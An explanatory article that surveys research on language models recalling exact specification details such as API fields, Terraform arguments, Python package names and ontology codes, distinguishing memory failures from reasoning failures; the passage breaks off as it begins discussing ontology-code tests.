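# How language models fail to recall exact specification details, and how that differs from failing to reason

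## What a specification detail is, and what recall and reasoning mean

A technical specification defines the form of files, messages or names so that software from different makers can work together. Programmers rely on specifications for web services, file formats and programming libraries. Biomedical researchers rely on registries that give each symptom, gene or part of a cell a standard code. Much of such a document is explanation, which a reader can safely paraphrase. The rest consists of specification details, which are strings and values that a reader must reproduce exactly: the name of a field or file, a data type, a code, or an endpoint (the address and type of request that reach a particular function of a web service).

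Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, constantly have to produce specification details because almost every program or structured record needs them. Sometimes a model produces a string that looks right to a person but is wrong. This can happen because the model did not produce the exact string from what it learned in training, or because it had the right string available but used it incorrectly. The difference matters in practice because documentation in the prompt can supply a missing string, but it cannot by itself fix a faulty inference from that documentation.

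### One request to Google Calendar

Google Calendar has an application programming interface, or API, a set of requests through which other programs can read and change calendars. One of these requests creates a new calendar. The program sends Google's server a short text made up of fields, each with a name and a value:

```
{
  "summary": "Example Calendar",
  "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"
}
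```

The example comes from *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models. The task contains the string "America/Los_Angeles", so the model doesn't have to recall it. If a user asked for "Los Angeles time" instead, the model would have to recall that string as well.

The first field, "summary", is oddly named because it holds the name that people see on the calendar. Google's reference page for this kind of record, *Calendars*, describes the field as "Title of the calendar", and the record has no field called "title". The "description" and "location" fields both hold free text. The "timeZone" field takes a name from the time zone database of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Google lists "summary" as the only property required to create a calendar.

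Specifications of this sort often also have a machine-readable version. In a 2017 revision of one such file, Google lists "summary" as a string that is required when a program creates a calendar. Tools can use a file like this to check a request before sending it. OpenAPI, which Maninger and colleagues describe as the most widely used specification standard for web APIs, serves the same purpose for many companies' services.

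Suppose a model writes "title" where the request needs "summary". (This and the other wrong calendar requests discussed here are illustrations, not recorded model outputs.) A human assistant would understand the request, but the server's code compares characters, so the similar meaning doesn't help. The request therefore lacks its one required field. Google's *Handle API errors* lists a missing required field among the causes of error 400, "Bad Request". Google classes this error as permanent and advises programmers to change the request instead of resending it. The error at least alerts the programmer to the problem. Some software skips optional fields it does not recognise, so a misspelt time zone field could leave the calendar in the wrong zone without any message.

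The right string also depends on where it is used. Google's library for the Ruby programming language spells the field "time_zone", but the web request needs "timeZone". A model that uses "time_zone" in the web request has reproduced a real name in the wrong place.

A specification detail can also depend on the date. Garnier (2010), writing for the Google Calendar API team, showed how to create an event in an earlier version of the interface, where the event's name went in a field called "title". Google (2014) announced that it would shut down the older versions on November 17 of that year. So a model might write "title" because that is the ordinary English word, or because it reproduces a line that was correct in 2010. Garnier's example creates an event, not a calendar, but a model could easily carry the old name over from one to the other.

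### How a model holds a fact

A language model has no table of field names in which to look things up. It is a fixed computation containing a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training it receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that the procedure reduces is

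−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t. It is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that in fact followed.

Some text is hard to predict without knowing facts, even though this formula has no term for them. In Google's Python sample for creating a calendar, the record begins with 'summary', followed by 'timeZone'. Training on that sample, and on programs that imitate it, raises the probability of 'summary' at that position. The model stores the fact as this tendency, spread across many parameters that also serve other purposes. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) suggests that factual retrieval in language models draws on two mechanisms, learned associations between tokens and the model's embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words with related meanings tend to have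 similar lists.

Words with similar meanings, such as "title", "name" and "heading", can often replace one another in prose. That similarity can cause errors when an exact string is required, because every plausible alternative is wrong.

Longer details are harder to recall exactly, because one wrong character makes the whole detail wrong. For example, HP:0001337 is the code for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. Suppose a model writes the last four digits one at a time and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. The probability of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so a model that picks digits according to these probabilities gets the code wrong about one time in three.

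How reliably a model recalls a fact depends partly on exposure, meaning how often the fact appeared in the training text. Researchers outside the laboratories that train the models usually cannot count this directly, so they estimate it from counts on the web or in a large collection of documents. Pericharla and colleagues used PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

*Encoding* is the storage of a fact in the model's parameters, tested by checking whether the model can reproduce the fact in a context like the one in training. *Recall* is the production of a stored fact in answer to a request in a new context. In the calendar example, a researcher could test encoding by giving a model the opening of Google's Python sample and checking whether it continues with 'summary'. A model that passes could still fail a test of recall, in which the researcher asks in plain words which field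 holds a new calendar's displayed name.

### With and without the document

A model answers *closed-book* when it has only its parameters to use, and *open-book* when the prompt includes the relevant document. With Google's field list in the prompt, the model has to find the line whose description matches the task and copy the field name exactly, instead of remembering "summary".

Users may ask for a specification detail closed-book because they do not have the document to hand or because it is too long to include in the prompt. Maninger and colleagues count around 126,000 tokens in the specification for the workplace messaging service Slack, more than most of the models they tested could take in at once.

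Documentation in the prompt also helps only with the strings it contains. Google's field list gives one example of a time zone name, "Europe/Zurich", to show the format, but doesn't list the rest. A model with that page in its prompt is answering open-book for "summary" and "timeZone" but closed-book for "America/Los_Angeles", even in the same request. An evaluator therefore has to check for each string whether the prompt contained it.

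### Memory failures and reasoning failures

A *memory failure* is an error that occurs because the model did not produce a fact it needed, whether or not its parameters hold that fact. A *reasoning failure* is an error that occurs because the model drew the wrong conclusion, even though the facts it needed were available. By this definition, misreading a document in the prompt is a reasoning failure. The table applies the two terms to some example errors.

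| What the model has | What it writes | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task alone | "title" for the calendar's name | Memory: it did not produce "summary" |
| The task and Google's field list | "description" for the calendar's name | Reasoning: the list pairs "summary" with the title |
| The task alone, after noting correctly that the title goes in "summary" | "description" for the calendar's name | Reasoning: it had already produced the fact |
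| The task and the field list, for a user in San Francisco | "Pacific Time" | Reasoning: the list gives the required form |
| The task and the field list, for a user in San Francisco | "America/San_Francisco" | Probably memory: the form is right, but the database has no such name |

The third row involves *thinking*, which here means text that a model generates before its answer, either from a habit learned in training or because the prompt requests it. Thinking can reveal a reasoning failure even in a closed-book test, when the correct fact appears in the thinking but the answer contradicts it.

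The last row is harder to classify because a memory failure and a reasoning failure can produce the same wrong string. San Francisco's time zone is "America/Los_Angeles". If a model can't produce that name when asked for the time zones of the American west coast, it has a memory failure. If it can list the zones but doesn't connect San Francisco with the right one, it has a reasoning failure.

The cause of the "title" error is similarly uncertain when the field list is in the prompt. A habit from training, perhaps even from the pre-2014 interface, may well have outweighed the document. The error still counts as a reasoning failure, because the needed fact was available. The definitions classify errors by the information available to the model and don't specify the mechanism inside it.

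Wrong answers also differ in how they relate to the specification. A *near miss* resembles the right answer in spelling, format or meaning, as "time_zone" resembles "timeZone". An *invented name* does not exist anywhere in the specification or registry. "America/San_Francisco" is an invented name that is also a near miss in format, while "Description" is a real field used in the wrong role. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or states that it does not know. The model has still failed to produce the fact, but abstaining does not lead anyone to send a faulty request.

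### Codes to memorise and names to work out

The examples so far are wrong answers. Right answers also need careful interpretation, because a model can arrive at some strings without remembering them.

Pericharla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of biomedical identifier, and later fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on both to compare them. An *arbitrary identifier* is a code that nobody can work out from what it stands for. Tremor is HP:0001337 and ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. Knowing the word "tremor" and the code for ataxia doesn't help anyone work out 1337. A *meaningful identifier* contains a clue to what it stands for. The gene symbol for tumor protein p53 is TP53, and the symbol for superoxide dismutase 1 is SOD1. Someone familiar with the naming convention might well work out SOD1 from the name alone.

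A correct closed-book answer is good evidence of memory when the identifier is arbitrary. The HPO has about 18,800 terms, so even a random guess among its valid codes would be right only about once in 18,800 tries. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the identifier is meaningful, because the model may have inferred it from a pattern.

Both strings in the calendar request are of the meaningful kind, but the time zone is easier to construct. IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* explains that zone names normally consist of a continent or ocean, a slash and a specific location, as in "Africa/Cairo" and "America/New_York". A model could assemble "America/Los_Angeles" from those two examples without having stored it. But someone who knew only the purpose of the names could not deduce this convention, because others were possible. The contributor who devised it recalled on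 IANA's tz mailing list (2021) starting in 1993 with longer names such as "North_America/US/Los_Angeles", then dropping the country names because they were more trouble than they were worth. The pattern also produces names that don't exist, since many cities, including San Francisco, have no entry of their own.

"Summary" is a less obvious guess than "title" or "name", which would be more usual in ordinary English. However, *iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009), a standard for exchanging calendar data between programs, defines a property called SUMMARY that holds the short summary or subject of an event or a to-do item. A model that recalled that standard well, but nothing of Google's page, could guess correctly that Google uses the same word. Google's sample code also puts "summary" next to "America/Los_Angeles", so a model could complete this particular request by reproducing a familiar example,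 and then fail on a less familiar field of the same record.

There are three main explanations for why a closed-book answer is wrong because it lacks a needed detail. The first is that the model never learned the detail, usually because it was too rare in the training text. The second is that the model's parameters hold the detail, but the request does not bring it out. The third is that the model produces a plausible string when it is unsure, because its training and evaluation reward guessing over abstaining.

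## How often models write the right endpoints, fields and data types

How often a model gets a specification detail wrong from memory depends heavily on the kind of detail and on whether the model has to write the string or only pick it from a list. The most thorough measurements cover requests to web services. There are some good figures for cloud configuration, but very few for data types and file names.

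### 395 requests from memory

The Google Calendar request discussed above comes from WAPIIBench, which Maninger and colleagues built to test how much of a web service's specification a model can reproduce without seeing it. It has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four services: 174 for Slack, 167 for the project-management service Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. To create the tasks, the researchers gave each full specification to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can take in very long texts, and had it write plain-English tasks with the correct request for each. Automatic checks against the specifications caught nine faulty items. The researchers then read all 395 and repaired 58 so that each task would have only one right answer.

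The model being tested receives the name of the service, the task and the opening lines of a JavaScript program, and has to continue the program. The program then runs in a mock environment that intercepts the request before it reaches a real server. The environment records the URL, the HTTP method (the type of request, such as GET or POST) and the arguments (the named values sent along, including fields such as "summary"). Software compares this record with the correct request. It also checks the official specification to see whether a wrong URL at least exists.

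Each task comes in two versions. In *full completion*, the program stops after "axios.", the name of the library that sends the request, and the model writes the method, the URL and the arguments. In *argument completion*, the program contains the right method and URL, and the model writes only the arguments.

Maninger and colleagues tested 21 open models, which anyone can download, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows results for five of them. The two "request right" columns cover all 395 tasks, while the others cover only programs that ran.

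| Model | Request right | Method right | URL right | URL not in the specification | Request right, endpoint supplied | Arguments not permitted, endpoint supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 91% | 78% | 9% | 77% | 5% |
| Code Llama 70B | 30% | 89% | 72% | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 26% | 87% | 60% | 22% | 25% | 14% |
| CodeT5+ 16B | 6% | 85% | 32% | 39% | 12% | 25% |
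| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0% | – | – | – | 37% | 20% |

Code Llama 70B was the best open model in both versions, and GPT-4o got about twice as many requests right. Qwen2.5-Coder mostly did not continue the program from the middle of the line, so almost none of its code would run. Its score of zero is therefore not a memory failure. With the endpoint supplied, it did better than most of the other open models.

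Most open models chose the right HTTP method more than 80% of the time, but they got only 32 to 72% of URLs right. One would expect roughly that gap from the odds of guessing. The four services use five methods between them, and GET and POST alone cover 355 of the 395 tasks. A model that always wrote POST would be right 46% of the time. The wording of the task also helps, because programs usually create things with POST and read them with GET. URLs can't be guessed from such a short list, and 14 to 39% of the URLs that open models wrote do not exist in the specification.

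A URL that does not exist is a fairly clear sign of a memory failure. About 13% of GPT-4o's URLs existed but were wrong for the task, and these errors are harder to interpret because the model may have either failed to recall the right URL or misjudged which function the task called for.

When open models were given the endpoint, 6 to 31% of the arguments they wrote were illegal, meaning that the specification does not permit them there. Small error rates per argument add up across a request, so although only 9% of Code Llama 70B's arguments were illegal, 23% of its requests broke the specification. GPT-4o got 23% of its requests wrong but broke the specification in only 9%, so many of its wrong requests contained nothing illegal. In such cases, the model left out an argument that the task needed, added one that it did not need, or gave a permitted argument the wrong value. Some of these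 errors will be memory failures, such as putting a calendar's title in "description". Others may be misreadings of the task, so the headline scores do not measure memory alone.

### Common requests and rare ones

WAPIIBench gives a little-used endpoint the same weight as a popular one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) adds 28 tasks from programs on the code-sharing site GitHub to test models on requests that programmers actually write. The tasks come from 18 files with suitable requests, out of 277 that used the same request library. They cover 11 interfaces, including those of GitHub, YouTube and Telegram. The model sees the original file up to the request, without any lines that would give away the answer. The models tested are no newer than those in the earlier tests.

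On the new tasks, the open models that could produce working code got 47% of requests right on average, compared with 13% on the original tasks. The researchers think this is because the new tasks represent common uses of well-known services, which the training text probably covers well. That is plausible, but 28 tasks is a small sample, and the surrounding code may contain hints that the original tasks lack. The share of endpoints that do not exist, including misspelt ones, was similar, at 29% on the new tasks and 31% on the original ones. So almost all of the improvement came from requests with a real endpoint.

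When the models were given the endpoint, 39% of their programs for the original tasks still contained at least one parameter that the specification does not define. The figure was 20% for the tasks from GitHub, although several of those needed no further arguments. The researchers suggest that a model may know little about an endpoint it is given, whereas a model left to choose tends to pick a familiar one, even if it is wrong.

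The follow-up also shows how much a recall score can depend on the set-up. GPT-4o got 58% of full requests right, close to the earlier 60%. But when the endpoint was supplied, it got 59%, down from 77% on what appear to be the same tasks, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better at 63%. The researchers describe their changes to the prompt and software as minor. A difference of about ten points between two models on a test like this may therefore have little to do with how well either recalls the specification.

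### Cloud configuration

Engineers use the Terraform language to describe the servers, networks and storage they want from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. A Terraform file consists of resources, each with a type, such as "aws_route53_record" for an entry in Amazon's directory of web domains, and a set of arguments. Some arguments sit inside nested groups called blocks. Before it builds anything, Terraform checks all these names against the provider's official list and prints a message for each one that doesn't fit, which makes it convenient for sorting a model's errors.

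Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, used it in this way on GPT-4o. They gave the model 458 tasks and no documentation. Only 170 of the resulting scripts passed the technical checks. The other 288 produced 774 errors, most of which concerned names:

| Error | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Uses an argument that is not allowed | 326 |
| Leaves out a required argument | 140 |
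| Adds an unsupported type of block | 104 |
| Leaves out a required block | 64 |
| Uses a resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| Breaks the syntax of the language | 12 |
| All other errors | 84 |

GPT-4o made only a dozen syntax errors in 458 scripts, so it had clearly learned how to write Terraform in general. But it mixed up which names belong to which resource.

Nekrasov and colleagues also sorted the same 774 errors by what they thought had gone wrong in the model. They classed 503 as factual errors, 205 as omissions, 54 as failures of contextual reasoning, and the rest as syntax errors. They based this classification on the error and the script, without evidence of how the model produced the error, so the ratio of about nine factual errors to one reasoning error may not reflect how often memory and reasoning actually failed. The omissions are especially hard to classify. The researchers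 attribute them mainly to weak planning, but a model that fails to recall that an argument is required will also leave it out.

Reasoning failures were more prominent among the 46 scripts that passed the technical checks but did not do what the user wanted. The researchers classed 20 of the 42 errors in this group as failures of contextual reasoning. In one task, the user asked for a "serverless" cluster on MSK, an Amazon data-streaming service. GPT-4o wrote "aws_msk_cluster", a real resource type, instead of "aws_msk_serverless_cluster". This could still be a memory failure if the model did not recall the longer name and used the shorter one instead.

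Nekrasov and colleagues searched the provider's record of changes from 2017 to 2025 and found that few of the rejected names had once been correct. Only 17 of the 326 rejected arguments, 2 of the 104 blocks and none of the 44 resource types had been valid names that the provider later deprecated, or marked for removal. The researchers call all the others hallucinated, including about 95% of the rejected arguments. That figure probably overstates how many arguments were invented, because the search counted any name without a deprecation notice as never documented, which would include a real argument used in the wrong place. In the study's example, Terraform rejects "set_identifier" as "not expected here", a message that would also fit a real name in the wrong place.

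*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) covers the newest models in any of these tests: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote 510 scripts for 17 tasks from the same collection. Terraform's validation step accepted 85% of GPT-5.4's scripts, 80% of Claude Opus 4's and 79% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's much lower 37%, which comes from a different study. The 17 tasks cover only storage, encryption keys and private networks, and the researchers picked them for their relevance to security. WizardCoder 33B, an open model that other researchers had already tested in 2024, reached 78% on them, which suggests that they are not very demanding. The prompts were not all closed-book either, since half contained a worked example and a third listed attributes that the resources needed. With the worked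 example, the three large models produced slightly fewer valid scripts, while CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model, went from 50 valid scripts to 82 out of 255.

The kinds of error that remained are more informative than the totals. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by referring to a resource that they had not declared in the script. GPT-5.4 also made pairs of resources depend on each other. These mistakes concern the consistency of the script, and a better memory for names would not obviously prevent them. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often wrote arguments and blocks that Amazon's provider had accepted in earlier versions. For instance, it put the settings for keeping old versions of files inside the storage resource, which the provider has not allowed since version 4, and Vargas and colleagues ran version 5. This is the same sort of error as writing "title" for a Google Calendar event because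 that was right in 2010.

The evidence is thinner for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* describes a 2026 experiment on a model with extra training on Kubernetes configuration files. Up to 91.5% of its test files passed. The remaining errors mostly involved real names. The model sometimes put the "volumeMounts" field in the wrong part of the file, or left the required "verbs" field out of an access rule. Because the model was trained on this kind of file, its score doesn't show how much a general-purpose model remembers.

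### Linux settings and command-line flags

In a smaller study, *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) tested seven models on a single Linux file, pwquality.conf, which sets rules for passwords. They gave the models password policies in plain English and had them write the file five times for each policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini invented fewer than one setting per file on average. A model from Cohere invented the most.

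Linux ignores an invented setting. The researchers treat this as harmless, but a user who wanted the rule would have no sign that it was not in force. One of the invented names, "check_userpass", looks plausible.

BLOOM, an older open model, had the best record for not inventing names because it returned a blank file every time. A test that counts only wrong names gives a blank file a perfect score. BLOOM also scored well for correctness, because the researchers treated a missing setting as if the model had chosen the default value, as Linux would.

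Command-line flags are the options, such as "--help", that a user types after a command. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used 9,930 commands for 482 tools to test a program that checks commands before they run. The invalid commands were deliberate alterations of valid ones, so the study doesn't measure how often models get flags wrong. The checker caught about 92% of the invalid flags, but it also marked 10% of the valid commands as invalid because it had failed to extract some real flags from the tools' help texts. Anyone who used it to count a model's invented flags would have to allow for those false alarms.

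### Data types and file names

None of these studies gives a separate closed-book score for data types (whether a value should be text, a number, true or false, and so on). WAPIIBench comes closest among the tests of web requests. When open models got an argument's name right, they also got its value right 53 to 84% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 95% of the time. But the score does not distinguish values of the wrong type from values with the wrong content.

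The limited evidence suggests that wrong types are much rarer than wrong names. In the Terraform study, only 13 of GPT-4o's 774 errors were wrong or unsupported values, a group that would include wrong types. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, also found few wrong types when three small open models wrote structured medical records from 320 short case descriptions, with the rules for every field and two examples in the prompt. Of 960 records, 106 broke the rules. The first fault was a value outside the permitted list in 54 of these, a wrong format in 48, and a wrong type in only 2.

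This would make sense if data types are like HTTP methods. There are only a handful of types to choose from, and a field's name often gives a strong hint about its type.

Most of the errors Shen found were near misses. A model wrote "BD", which doctors in many countries use for a medicine taken twice a day, where the rules required the American "BID". Another wrote the billing code 74140 as "CPT_74140". The prompt gave the permitted values and formats, so these count as reasoning failures, although they look very much like habits from the training text.

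A wrong type can still do more damage than an invented name. Vaidya and colleagues found that if the minimum password length in pwquality.conf is text instead of a number, Linux reports an error, then falls back on its default rules and ignores every other setting in the file, including the correct ones.

These studies provide no usable measurement of how well models recall file names that a specification fixes. GPT-4o's Terraform scripts referred 23 times to files that Terraform could not find, but Nekrasov and colleagues counted these as problems with the surrounding environment and failures of contextual reasoning, not as wrong facts about Terraform. The password study involves a file with a fixed name, but the researchers asked for that file by name, so they didn't test whether models could recall it.

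### Picking an answer and writing one

Tests of models' knowledge of standards documents often use multiple-choice questions, which measure recognition. A model may well recognise the right field name among four options but be unable to write it without seeing the options. It can also choose the right answer by ruling out the other three, or by guessing at random, which works a quarter of the time.

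Models have done well on questions about FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, when given the possible answers. FHIR records consist of nested fields with fixed names. For *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025) wrote two sets of 150 multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o's help and had experts check them. GPT-4o mini got 95% right on general questions about FHIR and 94% on questions about its web interface. The human participants, who had all worked with FHIR, each answered some of the general questions and got between 76% and 94% right. Models did about as well at identifying a record's type from its contents, again with the possible answers, 17 in all, listed in the prompt.

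The researchers also had the models write FHIR records from 150 notes about patients. The prompt gave one field name, "resourceType", and specified that its first value should be "Bundle". The models had to supply the other field names from memory. To score the result, software breaks each record into pairs of a field and its value, such as "Patient.name.given" with "John", and compares them with the pairs in the reference record. The score is the F1 measure,

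F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's pairs that are right and R is the share of the reference pairs that the model produced. The best model, GPT-4.5-preview, scored 0.36. GPT-4o mini, which had done so well on multiple choice, scored 0.16.

To get a pair right, a model has to find the value in the note as well as remember the field, so these results don't show that models know only a third of FHIR's field names. GPT-4o wrote the notes from the reference records, and no model could recover anything GPT-4o left out or garbled. Idrissi-Yaghir and colleagues do not separate these causes of error. Still, the multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to how well a model writes records, since GPT-4.5-preview came first at writing them but scored below several smaller models on the general questions.

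Models can do much better on a narrower task. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) cites an earlier system, FHIR-GPT, which used GPT-4 to turn 3,671 snippets about medication into FHIR records and matched the reference exactly more than 90% of the time. That system dealt with one type of record, and its prompt included worked examples from which GPT-4 could copy field names.

Telecommunications has the most tests of this kind, mostly based on the mobile network standards from 3GPP, an industry body. One collection of these standards, TSpec-LLM, contains over 30,000 documents and about 535 million words. According to *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026), models answered 45% of questions on this material correctly on their own, and 71% when a search system supplied passages from the documents.

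Other tests contain thousands of questions but have little to do with writing exact strings. *MM-Telco* (2025) has 10,000 multiple-choice questions under the heading "Knowledge Recall and Understanding", though by the definitions used here they test recognition. *TeleCom-Bench* (2026) has 4,043 items on 3GPP protocols, as part of a wider test of telecommunications knowledge. *CellularS2-Bench* (2026) is closer to a test of recall, because some of its questions are open-ended and the answer to each appears word for word in a single clause of a 3GPP standard. The benchmark uses them to measure comprehension, but a researcher could ask a model the same questions closed-book and check whether it reproduces the exact wording.

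## How wrong names and codes resemble the right ones

Wrong strings from a language model rarely look like gibberish. Most near misses in names and codes fall into one of four groups:

| What the model writes | Example | Right string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real name in the wrong place | "time_zone" in a web request | "timeZone" |
| An invented name that follows the naming convention | "America/San_Francisco" | "America/Los_Angeles" |
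| An import name instead of a package name | "skimage" in an install command | "scikit-image" |
| The code for a related concept | GO:0060993 (kidney morphogenesis) for kidney development | GO:0001822 |

These examples are illustrations, and the groups overlap, since "skimage" is also a real name in the wrong place. The distinction matters for automatic checks of a model's output. Looking up "America/San_Francisco" in the time zone database exposes the error, but GO:0060993 would pass a similar lookup because it is a valid code for something else.

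Researchers usually measure similarity in spelling by Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For example, "time_zone" is two edits from "timeZone". The measure ignores meaning, so "title" is seven edits from "summary", the maximum for words of those lengths.

### Packages that do not exist

Most research on invented names concerns packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) set the baseline with 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half of the tasks came from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected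 package names from any install commands in the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task called for, then checked all the names against the registries' lists.

The registries had no entry for 19.7% of the 2.23 million names. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names in their 199,840 answers against the live registries. The table shows what share of the package names in each model's answers did not exist.

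| Model | Overall | Python | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

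Surprisingly, the newer models did only about as well as the commercial models of 2024. But the comparison is loose, even though both studies used the same tasks. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models to list packages. The tasks have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. And GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the tasks, perhaps including many of the harder ones.

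An attacker can register a name that models often invent and upload malicious code under it, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs that code. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware.

### What the invented names look like

In the 2024 data, 13% of the invented Python names were one or two edits from the nearest real name, 38% were three to five edits from it, and 49% were six or more. Spracklen and colleagues concluded, probably correctly, that most invented names are not simple misspellings. But the distance to the nearest real name is a poor guide to how an invented name arose, because the task may have called for a different real name.

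The registries also hold so many names that a short string will often be close to a real one by accident. Churilov counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Of the 104 names that all five newer models invented, 54 are one edit away from a registered name. Within two edits the figure is 81, but Churilov considers that limit too loose to mean much.

Closely related names can also be many edits apart. Programs load the image-processing package opencv-python under the name cv2, which is 11 edits away. Long invented names can likewise follow a real convention but be spelled very differently from any real name. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that loads "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger", a package that does not exist. OpenTelemetry is a toolkit for monitoring software, and the next line of the program loads one of its real packages, "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http".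 After the slash, both names have the word "exporter", then the kind of data, then where or how to send it. Someone who knew this convention but not the list of packages might well have guessed the same name.

Some of the wrong names are real but belong elsewhere. Of the Python names that Spracklen and colleagues could not find on PyPI, 8.7% were names of JavaScript packages on npm. Some of these matches will be coincidences, since npm had more than five million packages at the time. Eight other registries together accounted for only 0.8%. Very few of the names were outdated, as only 0.17% had belonged to packages since deleted from PyPI. Likewise, few of the rejected names in GPT-4o's Terraform errors had ever been valid.

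Many invented names recur when the prompt is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The names that kept coming back can't be accidents of random sampling, so the model must have given them a high probability.

In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from a single model. The newer models still make mostly different errors. On average, any two of them share about 22% of the names that either invented. But the 104 names that all five invented account for about 42% of the mentions in Churilov's data, though they are under 5% of the distinct invented names. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials, which may call a package by an informal name, or that they all overextended the same naming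 conventions.

Models can often recognise an invented name once they see it. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, and three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. The correct answers may come from some knowledge of what is on PyPI, or some invented names may just look odd.

### Import names and package names

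Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another. The image library Pillow is installed as "Pillow" but imported as "PIL", and scikit-image is imported as "skimage". A model that puts "skimage" in an install command has made an error, but "import skimage" is correct. A researcher who looks up names from import statements on PyPI may therefore count correct code as wrong.

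This problem probably accounts for much of the error rate in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), which studies small models that programmers can run on their own computers. Raj and Sahu built a program that checks package names and tested it on 300 prompts, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. The program flagged 179 of 823 names, or 21.7%, which matches the 2024 figure for open models by coincidence.

Of the 179 flagged names, 90 exist on PyPI. The program flagged these because their registry entries looked suspicious, for instance by having no link to the source code. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, "faiss" for 10 and "skimage" for 1. Raj and Sahu treat such names as low-quality lookalikes that the model wrongly recommended, but many more likely come from correct import statements. The program reads import lines as well as install commands, and it translates an import name into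 a package name only when PyPI has no entry for the import name.

The remaining 89 names, or 11%, do not exist on PyPI. About a third of the prompts were adversarial, and some of those were meant to make the model invent a package, so even this rate isn't typical.

Churilov excluded known import names of real packages. This was the largest of several corrections that lowered the study's earlier figures by about a fifth. A few similar errors remain among the 104 shared names. Four are modules of Ember, a JavaScript toolkit. Programs can import these modules by name, but they exist only inside Ember's main package.

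Python's standard library modules, which need no installation, cause a similar problem. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting them as invented packages would have raised the hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

Results for Rust, whose packages are called crates, need even more caution. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that 22% of the crate names in code from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, did not exist. About 45% of these were names of real modules, which the researchers think the models mistook for crates. Of the rest, 86% were within five edits of a real crate's name, compared with 51% for Python in the 2024 study.

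Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that invented names stay closer to real ones in Rust. But their software seems to have counted data types, such as HashMap, as crates. Half of the ten most frequent "crates" are standard Rust names with a stray "t" in front, which looks like part of a tab character. The 86% may therefore have more to do with how the software extracted names than with what the models recalled.

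### Real codes for the wrong concept

Package names are mostly meaningful, so a model can construct a plausible one from its parts. Arbitrary identifiers give it much less to build from. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on codes from the Gene Ontology, which describes what gene products do; Uberon, which covers animal anatomy; ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases; and Wikidata, a general knowledge base. Each model was given a label, such as "kidney development", and asked for its code.

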